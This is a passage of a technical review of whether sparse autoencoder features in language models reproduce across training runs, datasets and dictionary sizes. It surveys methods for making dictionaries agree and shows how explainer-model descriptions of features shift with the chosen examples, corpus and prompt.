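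Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the features of one GPT-2 dictionary and kept the explanations that scored above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

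Removing unstable features does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues separately deleted random groups of stable and unstable features, making the unstable groups four times as large to compensate for their lower firing rates. On average, this more than compensated, since four unstable features fire on about 0.72% of tokens in total and one stable feature on 0.44%. Deleting the unstable groups barely changed explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while deleting the stable groups did far more harm to both.

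This is reassuring if a dictionary is needed only to summarize the activations, but less so if the goal is to find a particular concept, because an unstable feature can be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found a feature in one Pythia dictionary that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A scorer using that explanation reached 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the feature's assigned partner in another dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might never have learned that such a feature could be found. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the nine runs had higher explanation scores.

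When two features match well, their explanations usually agree. Song and colleagues' similarity ratings averaged 8.28 out of 10 for the best-matched pairs and 1.71 for pairs with a cosine below 0.113. The pairs in the second group exist only because one-to-one matching had to pair the remaining features, and their cosines are no higher than those of random vectors. In one such pair, the first feature fired on mathematical symbols and the second on the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. The 1.71 is therefore best read as the score for unrelated explanations, which makes the 8.28 stronger evidence of agreement.

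### Starting weights, data order and training text

In most of these experiments, changing the seed changes only the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the features easier to match. A separate team retraining a dictionary from a published description would probably change the data order too, so it should expect somewhat less overlap than these studies report, though how much less is unknown.

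Changing the training text appears to matter more than changing the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares TopK dictionaries of 12,288 features for GPT-2 small. About 55% of features matched when only the seed changed, compared with 29% between the Pile and RedPajama (two broad text collections) and 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories). The Pile and RedPajama dictionaries both used seed 49, so different starting weights can't explain their low overlap.

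Some of this loss is expected, since an SAE can't learn a feature for Python syntax from children's stories. This explanation is weaker for the Pile and RedPajama, which contain many of the same kinds of text. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small subject model and a single comparison for each pair of collections. Song and colleagues say they did not test changes of training data.

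Shared starting weights, by contrast, can make features look more reproducible than they are. The Gemma Scope dictionaries reportedly share a seed, so two dictionaries of the same size for different layers probably began with identical vectors. Some of their matches could be left over from that start. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a similar case with Archetypal SAEs, which were designed to make dictionaries more stable, and attributes their apparent gains to shared starting weights. Testing whether a Gemma Scope feature would return requires training a new dictionary from different starting weights.

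## Why training runs arrive at different features

A seed sets only the starting weights, but these can change which features an SAE learns. Training can stop at a poor solution that depends on the starting weights, and even if it reaches the lowest possible loss, several different solutions may achieve that loss.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a training run that gets stuck. Every activation is one of two true features, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the SAE has two features, only one of which can fire at a time. The run gets stuck when one SAE feature fires at strength 1 on both inputs, reconstructing each as (½, ½), and the other never fires. The squared error is ¼ + ¼ for each input, or 1 in total, although using a separate SAE feature for each input would reduce it to 0. Changing only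 the decoder can't reduce the error, because (½, ½) is the single reconstruction with the lowest total error across both inputs. Changing only the active feature's firing strengths can't reduce it either, and the silent feature gets no training signal.

Such traps are common in theory. Tang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss, each way of grouping true features that the encoder can produce has a corresponding trap. Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, only one of which keeps them all separate. Concepts that contain other concepts are prone to this kind of grouping. In one of their examples, one SAE feature fires only on Border Collies and another fires on the remaining dog breeds. If a second run split off huskies instead, neither of its dog features would exactly match one from the first run.

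The simplified loss assumes that an input rarely contains more than one true feature, but dozens of SAE features fire on a typical token. So we can't infer from the proof how often real runs get stuck. However, Tang and colleagues also trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that restarting dead features lowered the final loss, so ordinary training had not reached the best solution on that model.

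### When only one dictionary fits

Better training would make runs agree only if the best solution were unique. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which it is unique. In the simplest case, each data point is a multiple of one true vector. Suppose the data contain a point along each of *m* true vectors, no two of them parallel, and a dictionary of *m* vectors rebuilds every point exactly, using one vector each time. Each dictionary vector can rebuild points along only one direction, so the dictionary must consist of the true vectors, apart from their order, length and sign.

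When several features are active at once, the proof requires the spark condition, under which two different lists of firing strengths, each with at most *k* non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. Equivalently, no vector in any set of 2*k* dictionary vectors is a weighted sum of the others.

Song and colleagues adapt the resulting theorem to TopK SAEs. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both rebuild sufficiently varied data exactly with at most *k* features per input, they must be the same dictionary up to order and scaling. The theorem says nothing about whether training will find it. Its conditions hold to very different degrees in practice:

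- **Exact sparsity.** TopK guarantees this by design. An L1 penalty doesn't, and Song and colleagues think that extending the theorem to such SAEs would take new techniques.
- **Near-zero error.** Researchers can measure this, and real dictionaries fall short, as their explained variances show. Hillar and Sommer's proofs cover only noise-free data.
- **The spark condition.** One can test it approximately by decoding a list of firing strengths, encoding the result and checking that the same list comes back. An earlier version of the paper, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), proves that a dictionary satisfies the condition if this works for every possible list. If two lists produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, but it gives only one output per input.
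- **Enough varied data.** Nobody can check this on a language model, because it concerns the unknown true features.

The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data, *k* times the square of the number of possible combinations of *k* features. With 16 features, three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, which gives 940,800 data points. Hillar and Sommer also prove a version for randomly drawn data that needs only *k* + 1 points per combination, or 2,240 in total. But with 16,384 features and 64 active, there are more than 10<sup>180</sup> combinations, so no text could contain them all. These amounts are sufficient rather than necessary, and computer experiments suggest that less data is enough. Still, the theorem can't guarantee that two real dictionaries will agree. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real activations only as evidence of approximate consistency.

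TopK SAEs can closely recover the true features under nearly ideal conditions. Song and colleagues made 50,000 artificial data points in eight dimensions, each combining three of 16 known vectors. TopK dictionaries matched the true vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, while those trained with an L1 penalty peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. The TopK SAEs' *k* equalled the true number of active features, an advantage they wouldn't have on real activations.

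### Too many features or too few

Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether that number is even well defined, so researchers can't choose a dictionary of the right size. Song and colleagues show what a mismatch does on artificial data. Both scores are average cosines after one-to-one matching:

| True features | Dictionary features | Active at once | Match to the truth | Match between runs |
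|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | similar |
| 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 features for 80 true ones, the dictionary recovers the true features well but has 80 left over. Several SAE features can then be good matches for one true feature, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower agreement between runs to this ambiguity. But the scoring also widens the gap, because the match to the true features averages only 80 pairs, while the match between runs averages all 160. The score of 0.77 between runs could come from 80 pairs averaging 0.95 and the other 80 averaging 0.59, so the disagreement could lie mostly in the leftover features.

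With 80 features for 800 true ones, at least 720 true features can't have an SAE feature of their own, so the SAE has to drop them or blend them with others. This affects rare features most. In a further experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into ten equal groups, the most common of which appeared ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features representing a group was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 SAE features and the rarest gets fewer than two. If the SAE can represent only one or two of the 80 rarest features, small differences between runs can easily determine which ones it represents.

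Both problems can occur in one dictionary, with more features than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones. This may be why widening a real dictionary usually makes it less reproducible, even if it is still far too small to cover everything the model represents.

Changing a dictionary's size also changes the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any dictionary is canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smallest dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction,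 so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault, because training them favours compound features. If inputs combine one of three colours with one of three shapes, a dictionary with six features needs two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can use a single "blue square" feature, which is sparser but adds no information. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

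This evidence concerns the number of features rather than the seed, but it limits what agreement between seeds can prove. Even if every run with 49,152 features learned the same Einstein feature, that feature could still be a compound.

### Concepts that fill a plane or a curved surface

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that some concepts span more than one direction, unlike the true features discussed so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week lie around a loop, and those for colours, ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards the centre of the "Thursday" ones changed the model's output probabilities gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

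An SAE has no unique way to describe such a shape. Take activations spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary with three vectors in the same plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. (Two would not be enough, because firing strengths can't be negative.) A second dictionary has its vectors at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can rebuild the point at 30° exactly from two vectors:

| | Stronger feature | Weaker feature |
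|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 1.15 × the vector at 0° | 0.58 × the vector at 120° |
| Second dictionary | 1.15 × the vector at 60° | 0.58 × the vector at 300° |

A real encoder would only approximate these strengths. But rotating the encoder and decoder together by 60° leaves the average error and average sparsity unchanged, so both dictionaries have the same loss. The nearest vectors in the two are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7. PW-MCC would be 1, because it ignores sign and every vector has its exact opposite in the other dictionary. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because three vectors in a plane always violate the spark condition when two or more features may fire. If all the points lay along 0°, 120° and 240° instead, only the first dictionary could reconstruct each of them with a single feature, so sparsity would distinguish the two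 dictionaries.

An L1 penalty encourages an SAE to put even more features in the plane. Two perpendicular unit vectors need a total activation of 1.41 to reconstruct a point of length 1 halfway between them, while a single vector pointing at it needs only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if a dictionary has one set of perpendicular vectors for such a concept and its spare features just copy them, rotating one of the copies within the concept's subspace lowers the loss. Spare features therefore tend to spread out around the concept, and if the data fill a circle evenly, their exact positions are arbitrary.

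Bhalla and colleagues found this kind of spreading in five types of SAE trained on Llama. The SAEs needed far more features to reconstruct a concept than the concept had dimensions. For calendar years, some features fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds can divide the same shape in different but equally valid ways. Their main experiments compare SAE designs and settings, not seeds, so they don't test this claim directly.

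Gerasimov and colleagues do have evidence across seeds, from 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. The effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the decoder vectors spread, was about 620 out of 768 for stable features and 500 for equally large samples of unstable ones. The main directions of the unstable features in one run also described the unstable features in other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their decoder vectors did almost as well on another run.

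Unstable features come from a region that recurs across seeds, rather than being scattered at random. But this region has 500 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. It might contain many small subspaces in which the axes are arbitrary and differ between runs, or the SAE might do poorly there for some other reason. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from an arbitrary choice of axes.

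To test whether such a choice could cause instability, they built artificial 32-dimensional data by combining 100 vectors, eight at a time. Eighty of the vectors pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Across seeds, features for the 80 reappeared almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. As a group, the features for the 20 still occupied a more similar region from run to run than expected by chance.

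But a free choice of axes can't fully explain that 25%. In a plane, a cosine threshold of 0.7 counts any vector within about 45° as a match. If each run placed 20 vectors at random angles in the plane, a given vector would have a match in another run more than 99% of the time. The learned vectors must therefore bunch together or point partly out of the plane, which suggests that the SAEs also recovered the plane imperfectly.

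### Is there a true set of features?

Song and colleagues are optimistic that SAEs can recover much the same features in every run, given suitable designs and training. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's features as a useful way to break activations down, not as a universal list. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Bhalla and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that the model has definite structures but that some are whole shapes, and a single SAE feature covers only a piece of one.

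Instability alone can't show which of these views is right. In the artificial data with the plane, all 20 vectors were real, but the SAEs still failed to find them consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the vectors by taking inputs on which exactly one unstable feature fired, adding that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustering the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true vectors than the SAE's own features were. However, the method relied on knowing how many vectors to look for, which nobody knows for a language model.

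Artificial data also can't settle whether a language model has true features, because whoever makes the data puts such features in. Success shows only that an SAE can find them if they exist.

Comparing the runs' losses would be more informative. If runs disagree because some get stuck, the runs with the lowest loss should agree best, and better optimisation should reduce the disagreement. If runs with nearly the same low loss still disagree, the loss doesn't determine the features. The instability that remained on GPT-2 after longer training is compatible with both explanations, since a stuck run may stay stuck even with more steps.

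Another test would compare small groups of features. If a few unstable features in one dictionary span the same two or three dimensions as a few in another, and removing either group has the same effect on the model's output, the dictionaries probably represent one structure in two ways. Such groups can be hard to find by decoder cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues failed to group features for days, colours and temperatures that way, but separated the three concepts clearly by measuring which features fire together. Unstable features that belong to no such group would more likely reflect failed recovery or noise.

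A feature that reappears across training runs may still not be a basic unit of the model. One way to test this is to train larger dictionaries, where a basic unit should still appear on its own rather than merged into a compound like "blue square".

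## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

Researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement between runs by restricting which vectors an SAE can learn, by changing its loss, encoder or training text, and by combining several runs. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that a method works, because runs that share a seed, or that keep their decoder vectors frozen at the same values, agree perfectly whatever the subject model has learned. A useful method has to make runs with different initializations learn similar features, and those features have to be good.

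### Building features from data points

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere, including in directions that the subject model's activations never take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, make every decoder vector a weighted average of points from the data, plus a small correction:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert\lambda_i\rVert\le\delta$$

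The points *c<sub>j</sub>* are 32,000 cluster centres that k-means computes from the activations before training. Training adjusts the weights *w<sub>ij</sub>* and the corrections λ<sub>i</sub>, whose length can't exceed δ. On the image model DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same (89.3% against 89.5%).

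Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the agreement to the starting point. Every run uses the same cluster centres and begins with each feature exactly on one of them, so two runs have identical decoder vectors before the first training step. Brzozowski and Chung also trained an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres, without the archetypal restriction. The table gives the average cosine after one-to-one matching, with explained variance in brackets:

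| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 (0.573) | 0.800 (0.937) |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 (0.542) | 0.830 (0.758) |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 (0.570) | 0.888 (0.914) |

The shared start alone gave more agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal method. Brzozowski and Chung then trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from independent random starts. The average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.12 to 0.65 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK runs reached 0.83, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. These tests cover only one layer of Pythia and pictures of rabbits, and they did not include a search over settings. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

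Cosine similarity can make dictionaries appear to agree more than they do. If activations have a large mean, every cluster centre contains it, so the centres all point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but after subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. On Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung reduced the average cosine between different centres from 0.362 to 0.002 by subtracting the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

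### Tying the encoder to the decoder

*Aligned Training* restricts the encoder instead. It requires the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder vector to be exactly 1. If a single feature is to reconstruct an activation perfectly, with no biases, this condition has to hold, because the encoder must read back the same strength that the decoder writes. The method trains a free row *A<sub>i</sub>* and computes the encoder row *e<sub>i</sub>* from it:

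$$e_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

With *d<sub>i</sub>* = (1, 0) and *A<sub>i</sub>* = (0.4, 0.3), the dot product is 0.4. The formula adds the missing 0.6 along *d<sub>i</sub>*, which gives *e<sub>i</sub>* = (1, 0.3). The second coordinate stays free, so the encoder can still take account of other features. Setting the encoder row equal to the decoder vector removes that freedom, and it worsened reconstruction in the paper's comparison.

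Aligned training requires no extra data and adds no settings to tune. It improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, it cut dead features from about 20% with standard L1 training to almost none. On Gemma, with about 65,000 features, decoder vectors from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training, although the paper plots this gain without giving a number. Some of the gain may come from fewer dead features.

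*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared weights. On images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the share of live features common to different seeds from 1.9% to 22.5%.

### Changing the loss

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the features a fixed order. Their loss asks the first feature to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two together, and so on:

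$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{F}p_\ell\,\lVert h-\hat h_{1:\ell}\rVert^2$$

Here *ĥ*<sub>1:ℓ</sub> is the reconstruction from those of the first ℓ features that pass the TopK rule, and *p*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the weight on that stage. The first feature appears in every term, so putting the most useful feature first lowers the loss. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few such stages, so the features within each group remain interchangeable.

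Wang and colleagues give a theorem that, under the spark condition, the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. But the order must also depend on strength. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of inputs at strength 1, and another, at right angles to it, fires on 5% at strength 3. Leaving out the first adds 0.1 to the average squared error, and leaving out the second adds 0.45, so minimizing the loss recovers the rarer one first. This problem didn't arise in their artificial data because all the features had the same distribution of strengths.

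On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features, the ordered dictionaries agreed better than Matryoshka ones on the early features but worse on average. Their advantage over one Matryoshka variant disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. They also reconstructed activations slightly worse and needed more compute to train. A milder version, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of *k*. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, with 64 active features, it raised the stable share from 52.2% to 71.6% and lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876.

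Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, because unstable features contribute little to ordinary reconstruction. This reduced instability, but explained variance fell substantially.

### Solving for each input's firing strengths

The errors of a standard one-step encoder feed into every update of the decoder. Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats the following steps on each batch of activations:

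1. With the decoder vectors fixed, an iterative solver finds the non-negative strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, separately for each activation.
2. The method keeps the features this selects and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. It updates the decoder to reduce the remaining error, with an extra penalty when two features that fire together have very similar vectors.

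Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Between seeds, ConSDL's average decoder similarity was 0.84 and its average correlation of firing strengths was 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six alternatives, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best alternative on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly improves agreement on when features fire, and comparing only decoder vectors would miss most of the gain. Its reconstruction was similar to that of the SAEs. Solving for every activation adds computation to training, and Choi and colleagues have not tested models with billions of parameters.

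The third step's extra penalty keeps duplicate features from inflating the agreement between runs. Without it, ConSDL scored higher on decoder similarity for the vision model CLIP (0.85, versus 0.78 with the penalty), but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Many copies of one easily found direction can all match features in another run, which raises the average similarity without adding any concepts.

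### Training on the model's own text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike anything the subject model has learned. They had each model generate the SAE training text from only the start-of-document marker, then trained two TopK SAEs on that text with different seeds.

With this method, 29.1% of features matched between seeds for Pythia 2.8B, compared with 12.8% to 22.3% with three instruction-and-answer datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, the gain over two of those datasets was less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary web text from the Pile gave more matches than the method on all five models in that comparison, including 22.2% against 18.4% on Llama 3.2 3B. With only two seeds per setting, the smaller differences could be noise.

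Limited variety in the generated texts may explain the result. Their first tokens covered only 0.4% to 21% of each model's vocabulary, and Cho and colleagues suggest sampling more varied openings. For general-purpose language models, the evidence so far favours training on broad web text if the aim is for dictionaries to agree.

### Combining several runs

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs in parallel and reward them for being similar. Their method, Mutual Feature Regularization, adds a penalty proportional to 1 − MMCS, averaged over all pairs of SAEs, and restarts an SAE if too many of its features are inactive. Agreement within such a group can't count as replication, because the SAEs are trained to agree. A fair test would train two groups separately and compare them.

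The method needs as many training runs as there are SAEs in the group. In a test on GPT-2 small with five SAEs of different sparsity, reconstruction error fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at *k* = 6 but rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at *k* = 30.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions. This reduces the random part of the reconstruction error, but the result is one very large dictionary. Eight TopK SAEs with *k* = 64 would together use 512 features per token, many of them near-copies. Larger dictionaries also make matches easier to find. A feature with a 40% chance of a match in one new run has a 98% chance of a match somewhere in eight (1 − 0.6<sup>8</sup>), even though no individual run is more reproducible.

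Gerasimov and colleagues' pooling method keeps the dictionary at its original size:

1. Train several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights.
2. Go through all their features one by one. Add a feature to the pool only if its cosine with every feature already there is below 0.7.
3. For each feature in the pool, calculate the share of the source SAEs that contain a match.
4. Keep the 16,384 features with the highest shares and build a new SAE from them.
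5. Train the new SAE for about 2 million tokens, 0.2% of the billion used for each source SAE.

The result of the second step depends on the order of the features. For example, if three vectors lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.77 and the outer two have a cosine of 0.17. If the middle vector comes first, it excludes both others, but if an outer one comes first, both outer vectors stay in the pool.

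A modest number of source SAEs supplied enough stable features to fill most of the new dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The same procedure with the least recurrent features did worse than a randomly initialised SAE after 2 million tokens, so the brief training alone can't explain the success. The training also made some of the selected features less stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions help reconstruction.

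Pooling takes a lot of compute, since ten source SAEs require ten full training runs. It also discards features that appear in few runs, which can be meaningful, like the Pythia feature for country names in Supreme Court citations. The stability figures measure how often the selected features appear in ordinary runs. Building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and comparing them would test the whole procedure.

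### Whether the shared features are right

Several of these papers also test whether the features are correct or useful:

| Method | Known answer | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | objects in image collages: accuracy 0.95, TopK 0.81 | similarity to a classifier's class vectors: 0.56 on the image model ConvNeXt (TopK 0.17), 0.62 on ResNet (TopK 0.31) |
| Aligned training | none | removing a misleading cue from a classifier: better on Pythia, mixed on Gemma |
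| Ordered features | cosine with true vectors: 0.81, TopK 0.48 | none |
| ConSDL | near-perfect recovery in 16 artificial settings | classification from one or five features: close to the best SAEs |
| FaithfulSAE | none | classification: better than web text in 12 of 18 cases |
| Mutual Feature Regularization | recovers more of 512 true vectors | GPT-2's loss with the SAE's output inserted: 3.5% to 8.6% lower |
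| Pooling | none | classification and explanation scores slightly better, two concept-removal tests slightly worse |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. Each collage contained four objects from a list of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The archetypal SAE's score of 0.95 is well above that range, but TopK's 0.81 is barely above the top of it. The shared cluster centres might also explain the archetypal result, and initializing a TopK SAE with the same centres would test this. In the GPT-2 test of Mutual Feature Regularization, inserting any of the SAEs raised the model's loss from 3.12 to above 9, so even the improved SAEs lost most of the information the model uses to predict text.

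The artificial data also show that agreement between runs is an imperfect measure of correctness. Across the methods and settings that Choi and colleagues tested, the correlation between decoder agreement and recovery of the true vectors was 0.90, partly because easier settings raise both scores for every method. In Wang and colleagues' data, TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.572 with one another but only 0.479 with the true vectors, so they shared some of their mistakes. Runs of one Matryoshka variant agreed with one another slightly less than TopK runs did but matched the true vectors slightly better.

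Marks and colleagues found that features that were more alike in two separately trained SAEs also tended to be closer to a true vector, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 15 of the 512 features in each SAE were shared mistakes, which closely matched a feature in the other SAE but no true vector. These features rarely fired, and restarting SAEs that had many inactive features reduced the number of shared mistakes to about five.

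The true vectors in a real model are unknown, so dictionaries have to be judged by a practical test, which can favour a different dictionary than agreement between seeds does. Cho and colleagues' SAEs agreed less between seeds than those trained on the Pile, but they usually gave better results in classification. In five of seven models, they also had fewer features that fired indiscriminately on random tokens.

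## How explanations change with the examples, the prompt and the explainer model

A feature's explanation can change even if the dictionary stays the same. The explainer model has to infer the rule that makes the feature fire from a few dozen text snippets in a prompt, so different snippets, a different prompt or a different explainer can produce a different explanation.

### Choosing the examples

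The choice of snippets can change an explanation considerably, as one feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B shows. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only the snippets on which the feature fired most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, for example in chemistry or computing. With snippets sampled at random from all the firings, the description covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Apparently the feature also fires on words that start like "buffer", which were missing from the strongest snippets.

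Paulo and colleagues scored both descriptions in two ways. In detection, the scorer decides from the explanation whether a snippet makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the feature really fires on them. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either test. They also report a second feature, for which the broader sample made things worse:

| Feature | Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing |
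|---|---|---|---|
| "buffer" | strongest firings only | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| "buffer" | random sample of all firings | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| food | strongest firings only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| food | random sample of all firings | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The usual test in that paper uses 100 snippets where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 where it does not fire. A detection accuracy of 0.74 means 148 correct answers out of 200. If those include all 100 snippets where the feature does not fire, the narrow description identified only 48 of the 100 where it does, compared with 86 for the broad one. A test limited to strong firings would have missed most of this difference.

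For the second feature, the strongest snippets led to a description of food, often leftovers, and of people eating, serving or storing it. The random sample contained so much else that the explainer missed this pattern and wrote about tokens next to prepositions, articles and words for quantity. So neither sampling rule is reliable for every feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes the two as a compromise, using up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range.

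These large effects barely show in the averages. Across more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with either a random sample or an even spread over firing strengths. Increasing the number of snippets from 10 to 40 raised the median from 0.71 to 0.74, and going to 60 brought no further gain. Changing the length of the snippets hardly affected the scores, but Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token snippets to fail for features that depend on longer passages.

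### The corpus and the BERT illusion

The examples also depend on the text collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before anyone used SAEs on language models. They read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about past events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and bags.

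Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear and simple meaning, but across four collections Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also had two people look for patterns without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both people found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons and in 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Both also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern did not show that a neuron was a meaningful unit.

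Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties of the data. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. As a result, the top sentences along almost any direction resemble each other, but a different dataset produces a different group of similar sentences. The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

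This should affect SAE features less, since SAEs are meant to separate unrelated meanings. When Paulo and colleagues took their examples from the Pile instead of RedPajama, the median detection score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. But both datasets are broad, and similar medians don't show that individual features received the same explanation.

The corpus also determines which features can be explained, because a feature that never fires supplies no examples. In 10 million tokens of RedPajama, 15% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 never fired, compared with 1% in the Pile.

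### What the prompt asks for

Two published prompts give the explainer quite different instructions. Paulo and colleagues ask for a short description and forbid lists of possible interpretations, so even a feature with two unrelated uses has to get a single description. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tell the explainer to focus on the highlighted tokens, to ignore the rest of the sentence unless it is essential, and to say so if there is no coherent concept. For feature 5923, the percent-sign feature in Gemma 2 2B, the *FADE* prompt would favour "the percent sign" over "percentages in financial news", even if every example came from financial news.

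The worked examples in a prompt may also influence the style of the answer. Puri and colleagues' prompt includes the sample answer "Presence of the word 'all'", while Paulo and colleagues' includes "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". An explainer that imitates these examples will tend to name a word in the first case and a theme in the second.

To measure such effects, Puri and colleagues developed FADE, a set of four scores:

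- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the description alone. The score measures how well the feature's firing separates them from ordinary text.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model marks which ordinary texts contain the described concept. The score measures whether the feature fires more strongly on those texts.
- **Purity.** On the same texts, this measures whether strong firings occur only where the concept is present.
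- **Faithfulness.** This measures whether changing the feature's strength makes the subject model write about the concept.

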